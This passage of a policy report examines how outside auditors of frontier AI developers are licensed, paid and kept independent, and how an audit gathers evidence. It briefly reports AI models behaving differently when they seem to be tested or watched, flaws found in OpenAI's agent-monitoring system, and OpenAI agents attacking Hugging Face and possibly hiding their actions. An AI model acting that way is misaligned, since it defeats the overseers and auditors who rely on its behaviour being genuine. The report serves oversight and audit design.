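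Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, praises this power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work "does not hold up in the field". But for catastrophic risks, failure in the field might mean an epidemic. An authority that wants to act earlier needs other evidence, such as another assessor's tests of the same safeguards. Revocation would also be awkward if only two IVOs held licences and the remaining one could not take on more clients. The June draft mentioned suspension and other discipline. The July bill instead requires the Under Secretary to write rules on when an IVO must take corrective action or lose its licence. Those rules could include a milder first step.

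### Notified bodies in the EU

The EU AI Act already has a system for approving outside assessors, called notified bodies, but it covers certain high-risk AI systems and not general-purpose models. An assessor applies to the notifying authority of the member state where it is established. That authority checks the applicant's independence, staff, procedures and cybersecurity, then notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence.

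Once admitted, the body can work for companies throughout the EU, and its national authority can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. Letting other governments object is a useful safeguard because the 27 countries share one market, so a lenient authority in one affects them all. American states might want a similar right if they agreed to accept one another's auditors.

Larkfield would therefore not need a certificate for its model. Providers assess even many high-risk systems themselves, including most of those used for hiring and credit. Notified bodies are needed mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. If a manufacturer built Larkfield's model into a diagnostic device, a notified body might have to assess the device. It would check for wrong diagnoses and would have little reason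 to ask whether the model could help someone grow a pathogen.

### The accreditation chain

Accreditation adds another layer of oversight by checking the firms that certify companies. Accreditation bodies, such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in the United Kingdom, are themselves governed by the international standard ISO/IEC 17011. They assess certification firms against ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for firms that audit management systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for firms that audit AI management systems. An accredited firm can then certify Larkfield against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard.

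If Calder sought this accreditation, assessors would visit its office, read its files, examine its auditors' qualifications and watch them audit a client. The accreditation would cover a defined scope and require a full reassessment within five years, with checks in between. This existing process is more thorough than any admission process the American texts describe.

But Calder could pass every stage of this chain and still be unable to judge whether Larkfield's safeguards work, because the chain tests the ability to audit how a company is managed. An accredited firm has shown that it can check whether Larkfield made someone responsible for the filter, recorded its failures and reviewed them. Accreditation doesn't require the firm to get past the filter, measure how much the model helps a novice virologist, or notice that a model behaves better when it detects a test.

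ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, is a closer match for evaluations. Laboratories are accredited for specific tests, and they compare their results on identical samples. An AI authority could similarly give five evaluators the same model and filter. If four of them each got past the filter between nine and 12 times in 500 attempts and the fifth never did, the authority would have reason to question the fifth's work. The standard would be hard to apply to frontier models, however, because accreditation requires a settled method and attacks on these models change every few months.

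SB 813 directs California's agency to align its criteria with existing assurance standards as far as practicable. The agency could fill its list of IVOs quickly by treating ISO/IEC 42006 accreditation as sufficient proof of competence. Those IVOs would understand governance, but perhaps very few could test a dangerous model. Accreditation would work better as one requirement among several.

| Scheme | Status | Who admits the auditor | Competence checked first? | Term | Removal |
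|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 registration | Law; compulsory from 1 January 2029 | California agency | No | Annual fee | After notice and a chance to respond |
| SB 813 designation | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | California agency | Yes | None stated | Suspension or termination |
| FRONTIER Act licence | Pending bill | Under Secretary | Yes | None stated | Compulsory on certain findings |
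| Illinois compliance audit | Law; duty begins 1 January 2028 | The developer | Only by the developer | None | No state power |
| EU notified body | Law; high-risk systems only | Member state | Yes | None stated | Restriction, suspension or withdrawal |
| ISO accreditation | Voluntary standard | National accreditation body | Yes, including witnessed audits | Up to five years | Suspension or withdrawal |

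### How many auditors frontier AI needs

Strict admission is useful only if enough auditors can pass. Auditors have few clients. A co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act described its targets as a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Ball and Ramakrishnan counted five to ten American firms. The calculation below assumes eight.

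Brundage and colleagues put the cost of a moderate-assurance audit at $1 million or more, so eight a year would cost at least $8 million. If a full-time auditor costs $400,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, $1 million pays for two and a half auditors, and eight audits would need 20.

If four of the eight developers are also large enough to need continuing adequacy assessments, at $3 million a year each, that adds $12 million and 30 people, for a total of $20 million and 50 people. If all eight instead had high-assurance audits at $5 million each, the audits would cost $40 million and need 100 people. The staff cost, the $3 million and the $5 million are assumptions, so these figures only indicate the scale. Halving the assumed cost of an auditor would double the number of people.

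Even 100 people would be a tiny profession, and each firm would need the right mix of specialists. A firm with two specialists each in biology, cyberattacks, weight security, machine learning and internal controls would need a staff of ten. Three such firms would employ 30 people at a cost of $12 million a year, but compliance audits would bring in only $8 million. The firms could cover the $4 million gap if they also did adequacy assessments or had clients outside frontier AI.

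Narrow licences and subcontracting would make it easier to have enough auditors. The federal bill would let an IVO subcontract part of an assessment to a specialist while remaining fully responsible for the report. Calder could then check biological safeguards at several developers without employing cyber experts. Each developer could still choose its lead assessor, even if every lead assessor used the same two or three biology firms.

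The supply of qualified people is harder to estimate than the demand, partly because California's register does not exist yet. Many people with the right skills probably work for the developers or have recently left them. AB 1405 bars an auditor from assigning someone to an audit if the client employed that person in a relevant job during the previous 12 months. The rule is reasonable, but it removes some of the best candidates for a year. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework called for public or pooled funding for evaluators and support for new organisations, and called on the government to explore licensing.

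Admission could be expensive. In 2025 the Government Operations Agency estimated that the register then planned would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. AB 1405 lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If fees covered the full amount, 50 registered auditors would each pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, and 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000. The register covers many kinds of AI audit, so 500 may be more realistic than 50, and the final law may cost less than the 2025 version. Still, a university group that audited one developer a year could find the fee a bigger obstacle than the paperwork.

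The federal timetable could also produce a sudden shortage of IVOs. Every existing very large developer would have to retain a licensed IVO within one year of the Under Secretary licensing the first one with capacity for an engagement. If the first such licence came on 1 March 2028, all of them would need an IVO by 1 March 2029, even if the only licensed firm could take only one client. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report annually on the number and capacity of IVOs. Congress could use those reports to anticipate a shortage, but a safer rule would start the duty only once there were enough licensed IVOs to give every developer a choice.

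## Controlling conflicts of interest

Calder might not report a fault in Larkfield's filter when Larkfield is its largest client, even if a licensing test has shown that Calder can find it. The same conflict of interest affects auditors of factories and company accounts, and the best evidence on how to reduce it comes from an experiment with polluting factories in India.

### How Calder could come to depend on Larkfield

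Money is the obvious tie, but there are at least seven:

- Larkfield pays the audit fee. It could haggle over extra days of testing or offer a bonus for a clean report.
- It decides whether to hire Calder again. An adverse report this year could cost Calder several years of fees.
- It might also pay Calder as a consultant, perhaps to help design the filter. Calder would then have a second income to protect and would be judging its own work.
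- It can supply free computing credits. Attacking a model thousands of times is expensive, and METR, for example, received credits for one investigation. An auditor that cannot afford to test without them may have to stop when they run out.
- It is a likely future employer. A virologist at Calder who hopes to double her salary at Larkfield next year has a reason to be agreeable.
- It may share an investor or donor with Calder. A fund that owns part of Larkfield could also be paying Calder's rent.
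- Its model may be one of Calder's tools. If Calder uses the model to search a million log entries, Larkfield could cut off access or learn from the queries what Calder is looking for. The model might also miss faults of its own.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, India, ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year, because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the factory and the state regulator.

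The rules required auditors to have technical qualifications and to requalify every two years. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate for filing an inaccurate report. Yet auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Factories under the ordinary rules reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, but proper measurements at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

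Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible small and medium-sized factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For two years, 240 factories kept the old system and a randomly selected 233 had a new one, with four changes:

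1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice.
2. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. This covered the average cost of the work and left a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. These re-audits came from institutions that never audited this class of factory themselves.
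4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the colleges' received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare auditors' honesty under the two systems.

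| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings at 75 to 100 percent of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | About 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of dust readings were within the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59 percent were over it. Auditors had apparently invented numbers just low enough to pass. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

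Better auditors joining the new system can't explain the change. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen them. Higher pay alone doesn't explain it. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest measurement cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than the old practice, while the average payment rose by only 21,000, so an auditor who cared only about money and expected no penalty could have taken the higher fee and kept making up numbers.

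Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts. These factories had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of the average effect. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the effect to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, although the researchers have good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

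The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, which is some weaker evidence that paying for accuracy mattered. The researchers also argue that the changes support one another. An auditor that faces re-audits but still needs factories to hire it has a reason to seem lenient. An assigned auditor whom nobody checks can take a bribe. If the fee does not cover the tests, even an assigned auditor may skip them.

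### What the experiment cannot show about AI

The colleges could repeat an auditor's work with the same instruments at the same pipe. An AI authority could repeat parts of an audit by sending the same 500 harmful requests through Larkfield's filter or recounting the gaps in its logs. But it could not measure with an instrument whether Larkfield's head of safety has real power over releases. Paying auditors for accuracy works only where the authority has a reliable second reading to compare with the first, so it would suit tests of a filter much better than assessments of management.

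Dishonesty at an AI auditor would probably also be subtler than in Gujarat, where auditors fabricated numbers. Calder might decide, perhaps sincerely, that a six-hour filter failure was not "material". Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests, and a fine does little to deter a bias that the auditor hasn't noticed.

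Credit ratings may be a closer comparison because, like AI audits, they depend on judgment. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This was not an experiment, but it suggests that financial dependence also affects judgments that nobody can check with an instrument.

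The Gujarat experiment was also much larger, with hundreds of factories and, in the first year, 42 audit firms. A similar experiment with eight frontier developers and perhaps three qualified audit firms would be too small for its averages to show much. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, so they did not test whether factories would accept a compulsory levy.

Finally, the factories had a regulator that could penalize them. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories that later filed audits. If an AI authority received honest reports but could not act on them, Larkfield would have less reason to repair its filter. The researchers caution that their findings may not carry over to other sectors.

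### Who chooses the auditor in the American texts

Illinois, California and the pending federal bill all allow a company to pay its own auditor, and none has the government routinely choose the auditor.

| Rule | Illinois Act | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Law; audit duty begins 1 January 2028 | Law; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | Law; registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Pending bill | Pending bill |
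| Who selects | The developer | The company that wants an assessment | The client | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| Who pays | The developer | The assessed company may, at reasonable market rates | The client may pay reasonable compensation | The developer | Not stated, but presumably the developer |
| Pay tied to results | Prohibited | Prohibited | No specific rule | Prohibited | Left to regulations |
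| Other financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No operational or management dependence; the IVO must manage conflicts | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Same as Illinois | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | No specific rule | Prohibited | No specific rule | Left to regulations |
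| Jobs | No specific rule | No specific rule | No job-seeking during the audit; former employees of the client wait 12 months | No specific rule | Left to regulations |
| Disclosure | Conflicts of audit staff, and procedures for managing conflicts | Annual report on relevant changes in funding and governance | No specific rule on conflicts | Same as Illinois | Funding sources and revenue; a signed statement that the IVO has no conflicts |

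The Illinois General Assembly prohibited audit fees that depend on the result, which are the most direct way to pressure an auditor. But a developer can still pay an auditor in full for an adverse report and hire a different one the next year. The Act also does not define "financial interest". Shares would surely count, but a consulting contract or a gift of computing credits might not. The rule might also not cover an investor that owns part of both the developer and the auditor, because neither company would necessarily have an interest in the other.

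AB 1405 covers more of these ties because its general rule includes business, employment and "other" relationships. It also prohibits auditors from evaluating a system or assessment that they materially designed or operated for the client. The Southwest Power Pool had a similar conflict when it policed an electricity grid that it also ran. The law's weakness is that the auditor alone decides whether a relationship would impair its independence, unless somebody complains.

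The California Legislature also weakened the rule on auditors taking jobs with clients. Earlier versions of AB 1405, which CalMatters reproduces, would have stopped an auditor from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final text only prohibits people from seeking or accepting such a job while they are taking part in the audit, so they could apply as soon as their work on it ends. The Government Operations Agency could fix this without new legislation, because registered auditors must follow any further independence standards it adopts. Licensed accountants, who can follow their own profession's rules instead, might be exempt.

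The federal bill leaves its most important independence rules to the Under Secretary. An IVO would have to demonstrate independence from the AI industry, which is hard to reconcile with depending on fees from two or three AI companies. The regulations would have to require IVOs to report their funding sources and revenue, and to audit their own staff and leaders for conflicts. Subcontractors would face the same conflict rules. The Government Accountability Office would also have to evaluate IVOs' independence in its annual report on the IVO market. The bill prohibits result-based pay for compliance auditors but does not extend the ban to IVOs, so the Under Secretary would need to add it.

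The bill might let the government choose the assessor when the Under Secretary orders a repeat assessment. The order could go to "a licensed IVO", and the wording doesn't limit this to the one the developer hired. The Under Secretary could therefore try to send a second firm, although the developer might object and the bill doesn't specify who would pay.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

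Suppose Larkfield pays Calder $5 million a year and, if nothing goes wrong, Calder expects to keep the work for another five years. That is $25 million in future fees. Suppose also that an adverse report makes Larkfield 40 percentage points more likely to dismiss Calder at once. An honest adverse report then costs Calder an expected $10 million:

$5 million × 5 years × 0.40 = $10 million

Suppose the authority can fine an auditor for a false clean report. The expected fine is the amount multiplied by the chance that the authority catches the lie. If it catches one false report in ten, the fine must be more than $100 million to outweigh the $10 million. If it catches half, a fine above $20 million is enough.

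A firm of 12 people would go bankrupt well before it paid $100 million, and the amount beyond what it could pay would not deter it. Increasing the chance of detection, as the Gujarat re-audits did, is therefore more useful than writing an enormous fine into law. The Illinois fines are far too small to deter false reports, and they target the developer. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), developers face $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even if Calder had to pay $3 million and the state caught every lie, a false report would still leave it $7 million better off.

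The threat of losing a licence can be a stronger deterrent than a fine. If Calder had three clients on the same terms, losing its licence would cost it $75 million in future fees. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is $7.5 million, which is less than Calder gains by lying. With a 50 percent chance, the expected loss is $37.5 million, nearly four times the gain.

Lawsuits would add little deterrence under the federal bill. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. One reason for some protection is that no small firm could insure itself against an epidemic, and qualified firms might otherwise refuse the work. But immunity makes re-audits and a credible threat of losing the licence more important.

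Random assignment changes this calculation because Larkfield can no longer dismiss Calder. If an adverse report doesn't affect Calder's chance of future work, the 40-point drop in that chance and the resulting $10 million loss both become zero. Even a small fine and a small chance of detection would then make honesty the better choice. Larkfield might still have some influence, for instance by telling the authority that Calder is incompetent. If such complaints made Calder five points more likely to lose its future work, honesty would have an expected cost of $1.25 million.

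The table uses the same $5 million annual fee throughout. For simplicity, it assumes that an assigned auditor also expects $25 million in future work.

| Arrangement | Future fees at stake | Extra chance of losing them | Cost of honesty | Fine needed at 10% detection | Fine needed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield chooses | $25 million | 40 points | $10 million | $100 million | $20 million |
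| Larkfield chooses, three-year limit: first report | $10 million | 40 points | $4 million | $40 million | $8 million |
| Larkfield chooses, three-year limit: last report | None | Not applicable | None | Any | Any |
| Random assignment, some influence | $25 million | 5 points | $1.25 million | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Random assignment, no influence | $25 million | None | None | Any | Any |

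These figures treat the whole fee as Calder's gain. If only $1 million of the $5 million were profit, the cost in the first row would fall to $2 million and the fines to $20 million and $4 million. The figures also leave out Calder's other ties to Larkfield. Suppose Larkfield paid Calder another $2 million a year for consulting and was 40 percentage points more likely to cancel that contract after an adverse report. Over five years, this would add $4 million to the cost of honesty, and assigning the audit at random would not remove it.

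Auditors in Gujarat had the same three-year limit and still falsely passed 29 percent of readings, so the limit was less effective there than it looks in the table. One likely reason is that auditors with a reputation for leniency could find work at other factories. In a market of eight developers, a strict auditor would have trouble finding its next client because the other developers would soon hear about its last report.

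### Remedies when only three firms qualify

Every remedy for conflicts of interest rules out some possible auditors or gives specialists a reason to work elsewhere. The loss is minor in a market with 42 firms, but it could be serious if three qualified firms had to audit eight frontier developers.

Auditors depend least on developers when the authority assigns them, but a purely random draw could send a firm strong in cyber security to a developer whose main risk is biological. The authority could instead draw from firms licensed for the relevant kind of work. A developer should be able to object to its assigned auditor for a good reason, such as the auditor's consulting contract with a rival, but not because the auditor was strict with another client. The authority should also have to publish how it makes the draw, because officials could otherwise use assignment to reward friendly firms.

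Pooled fees work much better when auditors are assigned than when the company being audited chooses them. If Larkfield paid its $5 million into a pool and the pool passed the money to whichever auditor Larkfield selected, honesty would still cost the auditor $10 million. Upfront payment, which New York's attorney general got credit rating agencies to require in 2008, has the same weakness, because an auditor that has already been paid this year can still lose next year's fee.

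A badly set fee can also drive experts away. The researchers in Gujarat could calculate a flat fee from the regulator's known charges for sampling. AI audits vary more, so a single fee would overpay auditors of simple companies and tempt auditors of complicated ones to cut tests. The authority could approve a work plan for each developer and pay for the hours and computing it required. The pool could also buy computing credits at the normal price, so that auditors would not need them as a gift from the developer.

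Each change of auditor wastes knowledge the previous team had built up. If a new team needs three months to learn how Larkfield's systems work, changing auditors every year would use up a quarter of all audit time, while changing every three years would use up only a twelfth. Three former heads of the US Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of compulsory rotation when Congress reformed company auditing after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, but Congress did not adopt it. For AI, three-year terms look reasonable, provided the authority chooses the next firm.

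Barring firms from auditing their consulting clients is worthwhile, but it can leave too few eligible auditors in a small market. Three firms and eight developers make 24 possible pairings. If each firm consults for two developers and cannot audit them, 18 pairings remain. If each consults for four, only 12 remain, an average of one and a half possible auditors for each developer, which leaves almost no choice for random assignment. The authority could avoid this by requiring licensed firms to give up consulting for all frontier developers, but the firms would have to earn enough from audits and other industries to survive.

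A strict ban on auditing one's own work can also exclude the people who know a model best. If Calder had carried out the 200 hours of outside attacks on Larkfield's filter, it should not later judge whether those attacks were good enough, but another firm could. Calder could still inspect the security of Larkfield's model weights if it had the skills. This narrower ban would keep much more expertise in the audit than excluding Calder entirely.

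Cooling-off periods are harder for the specialists themselves to accept. A young virologist may never join Calder if that closes off the best-paid jobs in her field for a year. A narrower rule would bar her only from joining developers she had recently audited, and the pool could pay her during the wait. Paying three such people a year would cost at most $1.2 million, based on the $400,000 a year assumed earlier for an auditor's full cost.

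Disclosure requires almost no expertise, but it does little by itself. Illinois readers may learn that Calder has "procedures" for managing conflicts, but it would be more useful to know that Larkfield supplied 60 percent of Calder's income. A better report would give each developer's share of the auditor's income, the value of any free credits, the main investors and donors, and the AI models used in the audit. The authority could then assign a different auditor or order a re-audit.

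Three firms could not meet a strict cap on income from any one client through frontier audits alone. A firm needs at least four clients to keep each at or below 25 percent of its income, but eight developers divided among three firms average fewer than three per firm. Firms would need other business to comply, and such business may not exist for a small group of biological safety specialists.

With three qualified firms, a sensible scheme would assign each developer an auditor for three years, pay the auditor from a compulsory pool, and have a second firm repeat a random part of the work. It would prohibit auditors from consulting for current audit clients and require disclosure of any remaining ties. Illinois could not introduce all of this by guidance, because the Act gives each developer the right to hire its own auditor, and the legislature would have to remove that right.

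## Carrying out an audit

Suppose the national authority has assigned Calder to Larkfield for three years. Larkfield has promised in its framework that the filter will scan all customer traffic. But the filter failed for six hours in March, and in June an engineer exempted one large customer from it. Calder doesn't know about either. A good audit should find both faults, but a weak one can go through the same stages and miss them.

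### Gathering the evidence

The audit starts with its scope, a written statement of the promises, models, months and parts of the company that Calder will check. Calder wants to cover every model that Larkfield runs, including those that only Larkfield's staff use. Larkfield proposes covering only "the public product". If Calder agrees, the audit won't cover the exempted customer, which uses a private version. The scope should also let Calder follow a problem into areas not listed at the start.

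The access agreement then settles what Calder may see, where, and how it may use and store the information. Brundage and colleagues want these agreements to send disputes quickly to an independent mediator, because a developer can obstruct an audit by responding slowly. In a 60-day audit, Larkfield could use up half the time by taking ten days to answer each of three consecutive requests. They also suggest that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, as auditors in other fields do. Under a weak agreement, Larkfield could end access at any time and approve every word of the report.

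Calder's document request names specific records: every version of the framework, minutes of release decisions, contracts with outside testers, incident reports and the history of changes to the filter. A careless auditor would accept whatever documents the company had prepared, and getting more of them would not help. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and that auditors mainly need access to people.

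Calder picks interviewees from the organisation chart and the list of engineers on call in March, and talks to them without a manager in the room. One engineer mentions that the filter "went down for a bit", an outage that isn't in any incident report. If Larkfield had chosen the interviewees, Calder might have met only the head of safety and a lawyer. METR (2025) combined interviews with internal documents and written answers when it reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report. Using several kinds of evidence helps because the auditor can see where they contradict each other and look there next.

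Calder tests the model with the filter on, to learn what customers can get from it, and with the filter off, to learn how much harm the model could do if the filter failed. It sends its requests through a system that Larkfield cannot watch, so that Larkfield cannot adjust the filter to block exactly those requests. The requests should also look like ordinary traffic. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models adapt to whoever they seem to be talking to, and tend to answer AI company employees more cautiously. The effects were small on average, according to Krywko, but an auditor has little reason to accept the risk. A weak test would send published questions from an account labelled "audit" to whichever version of the model Larkfield supplied.

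Next Calder samples the records. The March failure lasted six hours, or 0.07 percent of a year, so a random sample of 1,000 conversations would have only about an even chance of including one from it. A sample of 3,000 would have an 87 percent chance. Comparing two complete sets of records works better. Larkfield's bills show 40 million conversations in March, but the filter's log shows only 39.68 million, and the missing 320,000 equal about six hours of traffic. Comparing the records for each customer also exposes the exemption, because one account has bills from June onwards but no filter records. A random sample of 100 of Larkfield's 2,000 business customers would have had only a 5 percent chance of including that account, and the chance could be zero if Larkfield chose the sample itself.

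### From draft findings to follow-up

Calder writes up both faults as draft findings, each with its evidence and the promise it breaks, and gives Larkfield ten working days to respond. Larkfield uses its logs to prove that a backup filter covered two of the six hours, so Calder corrects the figure to four. Larkfield also asks Calder to describe the exemption as a "configuration variance". Calder refuses, but prints the company's comment beside the finding.

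Brundage and colleagues want companies to be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. The authority can tell corrections from influence only if the auditor keeps the first draft and a record of every change. In a weak audit, the auditor softens the findings over a series of unrecorded phone calls with the company.

The final report goes to Larkfield's board and to the authority. It sets out the scope, the AI Assurance Level, the conclusions, the reasoning and the recommendations. The public summary leaves out secrets, such as the requests that got past the filter, but it should give the same verdict. Readers need to know that the filter was off for four hours in March and, for one large customer, from June to December, so a summary saying that it "operated effectively, with limited exceptions" would be useless to them.

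Three months later Calder comes back to check the repairs, because a letter from Larkfield saying it has fixed the filter is only another claim. Real engagements have sometimes stopped before this stage. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

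### Giving access without losing secrets

Calder could not have found the exemption from outside the company. Auditors need more sensitive evidence to answer deeper questions.

| Evidence | What an auditor can learn from it | A way to protect it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models, with and without safeguards | What a model can do before customers get it, or if the safeguards fail | The auditor tests the model remotely and never holds its weights |
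| Training records | Whether training rewarded dangerous behaviour; whether the company trained a model it did not disclose | The auditor reads them in a secure room and takes away only cleared notes |
| Monitoring logs | Whether safeguards ran and which alarms they raised | Software counts the records, and people read customers' words only when necessary |
| Records of internal use | What staff and AI agents do with models before release | The auditor uses a monitored company laptop on the premises |

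CNA reports that AI companies worry evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, a reasonable fear when there are so few auditors. A practice used in company mergers could partly solve this. The parties put sensitive material in a "clean room", an isolated physical or digital space that only a "clean team" may enter. Members of that team take no part in decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict of interest. For example, a Calder employee who had studied Larkfield's training methods would stay out of any commercial work for Larkfield's competitors.

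The METR and Redwood pilot strictly controlled access to confidential information. Each organisation sent one researcher, OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. An audit can also divide confidential information among several auditors, but someone then has to see all their conclusions, because a weak filter and poor protection of the model's weights may each seem tolerable to the specialist who finds it but be alarming together.

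Secure hardware could eventually let an auditor run a secret test on a model without either side seeing the other's inputs. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

Under staged access, an auditor starts with limited access and can earn more. Anthropic is developing three tiers, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In the lowest tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the middle tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact parts and they can challenge the redactions publicly. In the highest tier, they also get access similar to an employee's. Staging access makes sense for protecting confidential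 information, but an auditor should not have to earn the right to publish, because a company could then move the evaluators it found agreeable into higher tiers.

Redaction rules have varied widely even among METR's own engagements in 2026. METR (2026) discloses at the top of its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the whole post. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood were not free to disclose that it had done so. Anthropic was more open in March, when it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's published review (2026) discussed the redactions in the public version of that report.

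An auditor can accept many redactions if it is always allowed to tell readers that something is missing and whether the missing part would change their view. Otherwise, readers cannot tell a heavily redacted report from a complete one.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 29 July, METR agreed directly with OpenAI on the terms of an outside review, which no government agency had commissioned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported the results on 26 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, was under contract to METR.

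The agreement limited them to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed. The scope excluded the three things an auditor of OpenAI's safety controls would want to know first: how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were any good.

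The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI twice invited them back with more data. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request datasets but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

The team at first had about 285 agent transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, they received 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI had found with a broader search, some of which were also in the first set. To check for gaps, the team picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. Any auditor who has to rely on records chosen by the developer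 could use the same kind of check.

METR took no fee, but it accepted free OpenAI credits and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. That is within the range Brundage and colleagues gave for the entire cost of a limited-assurance audit. METR used the credits to run AI agents that read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, and the researchers could check only some of it by hand.

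Those reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was one of the models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They noticed no lies but were not confident they would have detected one. Having another developer's model read the transcripts too would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have refused to share them.

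OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond the outline and terms of the engagement. It allowed only thirty direct quotations from the models' reasoning, so the researchers paraphrased others. They state prominently that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. They also admit that their concern about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgments in drafting and editing. A compulsory audit would reduce that pressure, because the developer could not respond to a harsh report by refusing outside review next time.

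The Decoder reports that METR had argued a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. In six days, METR produced a valuable account of the agents' behaviour. Its work was an incident investigation rather than an audit, because the researchers did not measure OpenAI against any standard.

### What the White House Accord requires

The Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026 fits on one page. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company commits itself to four layers of control:

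1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended during training and deployment, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

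At Larkfield, the filter is in the first layer, the engineers who watch it are in the second, Calder is in the third, and the committee that reads Calder's report is the fourth. But the words "or evaluator" leave a large gap, because Larkfield could hire specialists to attack the filter for 200 hours, call them its external evaluator, and never let anyone compare its bills with its logs.

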